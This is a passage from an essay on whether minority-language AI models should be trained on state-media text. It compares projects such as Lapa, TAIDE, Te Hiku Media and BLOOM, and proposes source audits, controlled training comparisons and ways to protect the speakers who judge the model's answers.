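Lapa's filter covers only the text that the team added. Paniv puts Gemma's original training text at 6 trillion tokens, too many to check by hand. By that estimate, the filtered text is about 0.6 per cent of the total, though it probably has more influence than its size suggests because it comes last in pretraining. The team reports good results on its own questions about propaganda.

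The classifier estimates how true a text is, so a one-sided but accurate state article could pass. The team also aimed it at one foreign government, Russia's. A dev.ua summary of the project's goals mentions Ukrainian values and work for the defence sector, and the company that supplied the computing power wanted a model for military use. Many Ukrainians would support those aims while their country is at war. But a filter for Russian claims doesn't show how the model should treat official Ukrainian ones.

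Taiwan began developing a government-funded model called TAIDE in 2023, partly to avoid dependence on Chinese chatbots. Its developers continued pretraining Meta's Llama models on text in traditional characters, much of it licensed from public bodies and news organisations, including the state-funded Central News Agency. Choosing publishers in advance is easier to explain than a classifier's decisions, but it favours institutions large enough to sign a licence.

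Researchers in Lithuania have built a collection of propaganda that could help train a filter. They selected six websites with the help of investigative journalists and the State Security Department's threat assessments, according to Vilnius University's *The First in the Baltic Region*. An intelligence service may know a lot about hostile websites, but in a less free country the same method would let the government label its critics as propagandists.

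### Community control

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, began with its own recordings. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that the broadcaster has digitised more than 30 years of them, with around 1,000 hours of Māori speech, and uses only material that people contributed with full consent. Contributors keep ownership of their data. The organisation's licence, named after *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship), forbids uses such as discrimination and surveillance.

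Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License* for Kaituhi, one of its language tools, also prohibits anyone from using the tool to build Māori datasets or language models. The license argues that simply opening access to Māori tools, data and knowledge would allow a new, digital colonisation. This is almost the opposite of Lapa's approach, which earns trust by publishing the data. A community may prefer Te Hiku's approach if it fears exploitation, or Lapa's if it fears hidden political filtering.

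Consent also gets complicated when knowledge belongs to a group. The Spinoff quotes the view that individual ownership of data is a "very Pākehā" (European New Zealander) idea, because families and tribes hold knowledge collectively. A contributor might agree to share something that relatives think isn't the contributor's to give.

The best-known statement of such claims is the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. They apply to data about a people as well as data the people produced, so Tibetans could claim a say over Xinhua's articles about Tibet even though Xinhua owns the copyright. Similarly, the New Zealand government's *Māori data and AI guidance for business*, on data.govt.nz, recommends governance or advisory groups with the right authority over Māori data. Neither the principles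 nor the guidance can determine which group has that authority when speakers disagree.

BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, tried to involve speakers in choosing text for BLOOM, a large multilingual model it released in 2022. Fluent speakers and regional research groups proposed sources in their languages. These sources made up 62 per cent of the corpus. The rest came from a web crawl, and speakers helped to set its filters. The volunteers were mostly researchers, so they were hardly typical speakers. BLOOM's 46 languages also didn't include Tibetan, Uyghur or Turkmen.

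| Project | How it chose text | Who chose | Can outsiders inspect the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tianjin corpus | Unnamed archives and sites, secret word list | University researchers | No |
| Lapa | Classifier for Russian propaganda | Volunteer researchers | Yes, the text that the team added |
| Te Hiku Media | Recordings given with consent | Community broadcaster | Only on its terms |
| BLOOM | Proposals from speakers, plus a web crawl | Volunteers in language groups | Partly |

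### Auditing the sources and fixing the purpose

A community that starts its own project should first list every source, with its owner, date, amount of text and terms of use. For web pages, it can match addresses against the open dataset that Li and colleagues built, which keeps all seven levels of state control as well as the two-way split. It should also search for copied official wording and have speakers read a random sample from every large source. Auditors shouldn't accept a category such as "private collections" without the names of the institutions, unless naming them would endanger someone.

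It should then decide what the model is for, since the same article can be useful in one product and harmful in another:

| Purpose | What state text offers | Main risk | Reasonable starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising speech or scanned pages | Names and formal words | Slight bias towards official spellings | Include |
| Translating forms and contracts | Standard official terms | Loaded terms in unrelated translations | Include non-political documents |
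| Answering questions on history or politics | The government's own position | Official claims presented as facts | Keep separate and name the source |

Machine translation from Tibetan can add a political position that the writer did not express. China's government now uses "Xizang" as the English name for Tibet, so a model trained on its translations may use that name when translating a letter whose author wrote "Bod". When the International Campaign for Tibet asked about this change, DeepZang's answer attributed it to China's socialist system, national unity and the equality of nationalities.

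One model doesn't have to serve every purpose. A community might train a translator on official documents and build a history tutor without them.

### Training with and without the text

People can argue indefinitely about what state text would do to a model, so it is better to try it. A simple comparison of two versions is misleading, because the version without state text also has less text overall. Four versions would separate the two effects:

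| Version | Training text |
|---|---|
| A | Everything |
| B | Everything except state text |
| C | Everything, minus random pages until it is the same size as B |
| D | The community's proposed compromise, such as using state text less often |

The difference between A and C is the effect of having less text, and the difference between B and C is the effect of the state text itself. Waight and colleagues used similar controls in their Llama experiment. The project's page *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* plots the results at successive stages of training. A community could do the same to find out how much state text it takes to change the answers.

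The computing required is modest for a small language. FineWeb-2 has about 166,000 Uyghur pages, or 166 million tokens if each page averages 1,000. One pass through them with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10¹⁸ calculations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. An Nvidia H100, the kind of processor Lapa's team used, can do this in about six hours at 40 per cent of its top speed. Adding text in other languages, so that the model doesn't get worse at them, might multiply the time by ten. Four versions would then need about ten days on one processor, or less than a day and a half on eight.

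Results from a small model may not carry over to a large one, which has learned more about politics from other languages. The team should therefore repeat the most important comparison on the final model before releasing it.

### Asking speakers to judge

Speakers should compare pairs of answers without knowing which version of the model wrote each answer. They should judge the quality of the language separately from the fairness of the content, since a fluent answer can be unfair. The questions should include ordinary writing tasks as well as direct political questions.

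Small panels can easily give misleading results. If speakers prefer one version 60 per cent of the time, a team needs about 200 independent comparisons for an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual significance level. For a preference of 55 per cent, it needs almost 800. Ten people judging the same 20 questions would give fewer than 200 independent comparisons, because people tend to react similarly to the same question.

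The make-up of the panel may matter more than its size. Suppose that 70 per cent of judges living under the government find version A's answers fair, but only 20 per cent of exiled judges do. A panel split equally between the two groups would give version A 45 per cent approval, while a panel with nine tenths of its judges living under the government would give it 65 per cent. The two panels would reach opposite decisions by majority vote, even though both accurately report their members' views. The team should publish the results for each group and treat a large gap between them as a finding.

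The community should also agree before the test on which results would justify including the text. For instance, it might include state text only if the text clearly improves fluency and no group finds the model's political answers much less fair. Otherwise each faction can wait for the results and then choose the measure that suits it.

### Choosing, explaining and reviewing

Besides keeping or deleting state text, a developer can use it less often, label it, offset it or keep it for retrieval. If version D is nearly as fluent as A and nearly as fair as B, most groups may be able to accept it.

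The team should publish the list of sources, the filter's rules, the test results and the reasons for the choice, along with any minority's objections. If the list of forbidden words is secret, speakers can't tell whether the filter removes obscenity or politics. Some details may have to stay private to protect people, but the team can say what kind of information it is withholding and why.

A review of the decision after one or two years would be sensible because outlets can change quickly. Voice of America did when its parent agency went from independent to state-controlled within a year, and a reopened Uyghur news desk could change the balance of text. The team should also review the decision whenever it adopts a new base model, since that model brings its own training data.

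### The case for including state text

State outlets may supply much of the well-edited prose in a small language, so excluding their text could make a model write badly. If it does, speakers will use Chinese, Russian or English instead, which could harm the language more than a few slanted answers would. The best reply is that scaling laws suggest the loss in quality may be slight. But those laws don't measure the loss of a particular style, so comparing versions B and C is the right way to settle the question.

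Official vocabulary is a stronger reason to include state text. People need to understand a summons or a prescription whether or not they support the government. An insurance executive told Guo and Palden Nyima that DeepZang could explain policies to Tibetan farmers and herders, who have long faced a language barrier. Opponents can answer that laws, forms and bilingual glossaries contain the same terms without the political news, which is largely true, though a glossary gives few examples of words used in sentences.

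State archives are also evidence. Researchers documented the camps in Xinjiang partly from Chinese government tenders, budgets and official reports. A model that was not trained on such documents may fail to recognise official euphemisms when a user asks about them. Lapa's team had to collect propaganda to train its model to respond to it. But a historian needs the document itself, with its date and author, and training tends to lose both, so retrieval from a labelled archive would serve historians better.

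Some speakers agree with their government, and leaving out everything that reflects their views would misrepresent the community. But official media publish the same praise whether or not anyone believes it, so they don't show what these speakers think. Where people can write freely, interviews and letters from supporters would represent them better.

### The case for excluding it

Chatbot users usually can't see who wrote the text behind an answer, whereas newspaper readers can see who published an article. The headline of Tech Policy Press' *Language models trained on state media sources launder propaganda* compares this to laundering, because a state outlet's claim reaches the user with no sign of its origin. A community's own model could make this worse, since users would trust it more than a foreign one. Supporters of inclusion can reply that a chatbot could name the source whenever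 it relies on official text. This works when the chatbot has fetched a document, but much less reliably when the model learned something in training, where many sources have blended together.

Another objection is that including state text rewards censorship. A government that has jailed independent journalists ends up supplying most of the language's news, and the developer then treats the government's dominance as a fact about the language. This objection seems right about the injustice, but excluding the state's text doesn't replace what the journalists would have written. A developer who accepts the objection should therefore also fund independent writing.

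The people state media attack have the most direct complaint against including state text. In 2021 Belarusian state television broadcast an interview in which the detained journalist Roman Protasevich confessed to organising protests. His family and supporters said he had spoken under duress. A model trained on reports of the confession could present it as an ordinary admission of guilt, and could do the same with the confessions of less famous prisoners whom nobody is able to defend.

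A developer could remove accusations against named people and keep the rest of an outlet's articles. But for some prisoners, an official court notice is the only public proof that the state is holding them, and deleting it would help hide their detention. Their families are best placed to judge whether the notice should be kept. If nobody can contact the families safely, the notice should go into a labelled archive that the model can search but isn't trained on.

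The case for including state text is strongest for tools that handle other people's words, such as translators and speech recognition, while the case for excluding it is strongest for a chatbot that answers questions about politics or living people in its own words.

### When taking part is dangerous

A Tibetan in Lhasa who rates answers about the Dalai Lama for an exile project could face arrest. The danger continues after the test, because someone may steal the records. Phayul reported a cyberattack on a prominent Tibetan organisation's website, and fears of a data breach, on the same day it announced Monlam AI Studio.

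Statistical methods can hide individual opinions. Suppose each judge secretly tosses a coin, says "unfair" if it lands heads and gives an honest opinion if it lands tails. If 65 per cent say "unfair", about 50 of those percentage points come from the coin. The other 15 or so come from the half who replied honestly, so about 30 per cent of the judges think the answer is unfair. An "unfair" reply doesn't reveal what that judge believes. But the method needs more judges for the same precision, and it doesn't help if taking part is itself a crime.

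For political questions, a project should therefore not recruit people inside such a country. It can ask recent emigrants instead, and acknowledge that they differ from those who stayed. It can also read public comments. The International Campaign for Tibet quotes several from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, including one that calls DeepZang make-up to polish Xi Jinping's image. But censors have removed some comments, and quoting the rest may draw attention to the people who wrote them.

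A more capable model could also endanger speakers who never took part. In December 2025, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute warned that China was developing systems to analyse public opinion in Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian and Korean (reported in Tibetan Review, *China developing AI surveillance systems in minority languages*, 2025). An openly available Tibetan model could help police read private messages, whether or not it had trained on state text. A licence like Te Hiku's forbids surveillance but would do little to restrain a government. Some communities may therefore decide to keep their best speech recognition private, or not to build it.

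### Capture and dissent

Even a government that isn't authoritarian can dominate a language project. Ukraine's digital ministry is developing a national model called Syaivo, and more than 50 organisations have joined the effort, according to Odessa Journal's *Ukraine develops national LLM 'Syaivo' trained on cultural and archival data*. Government agencies, media and universities are among those supplying text, and an independent group of experts will test the model, according to Root Nation's *Ukrainian LLM is coming*. Independent testing is a useful safeguard if the experts choose their own questions and can publish results that embarrass the ministry.

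In exile projects, donors, religious leaders or one political party may control the money, and a small community may be reluctant to criticise a respected founder. Fixed terms for the people who choose the text, and a rule that no funder can appoint most of them, would make it harder for one group to take control. Te Hiku avoids some of this problem because it is an established broadcaster with its own listeners, but even a well-run organisation doesn't represent every Māori tribe or dialect. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech’s Values* (2026), ChatGPT already writes the standardised Māori used in schools and on national television, so a tribe might reasonably want a model that reflects its own speech.

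A minority that loses the vote should still be able to act on its objection. If the project publishes its text and code, the minority can train another version with different sources, and users can compare the two. This is easier with Lapa's open data than under Te Hiku's licence. A community that keeps its data closed could instead agree to give minority groups access on the same terms as everyone else.

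Some people may not want their language in a chatbot at all. A project can respect this by leaving out their recordings and writing, though it can't promise that other projects will do the same.

### Developers who never ask

Most large models learned Tibetan, Uyghur and Māori from web crawls, and nobody consulted the speakers. A community can't withdraw text that a company has already used, and enforcing a licence against a foreign company may cost more than the community can afford.

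A language community can influence companies that train models by making its decision easy to follow. A published list of sources, with labels and recommended limits, would help a developer who has no staff fluent in the language. So would a set of test questions with answers that speakers have checked, like Estonia's propaganda benchmark. Scroll.media's *27 AI Models Tested on Ukraine* reports that the test led to a recommendation that developers re-annotate their training data. A company is more likely to do this if the community has already labeled the sources.

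The community can also offer something the company can't get from a crawl, such as corrected transcripts or an exile newspaper's archive, if the company agrees to limit its use of state text. The harm from refusing altogether depends on the language. Withholding recordings might let government propaganda dominate the available text in Tibetan or Uyghur, but not in Māori, where the state media pages come from independent broadcasters. If a subject has 60 state pages and 40 independent ones, and the independent writers withdraw half of theirs, the state's share of what outsiders can use rises from 60 to 75 per cent.
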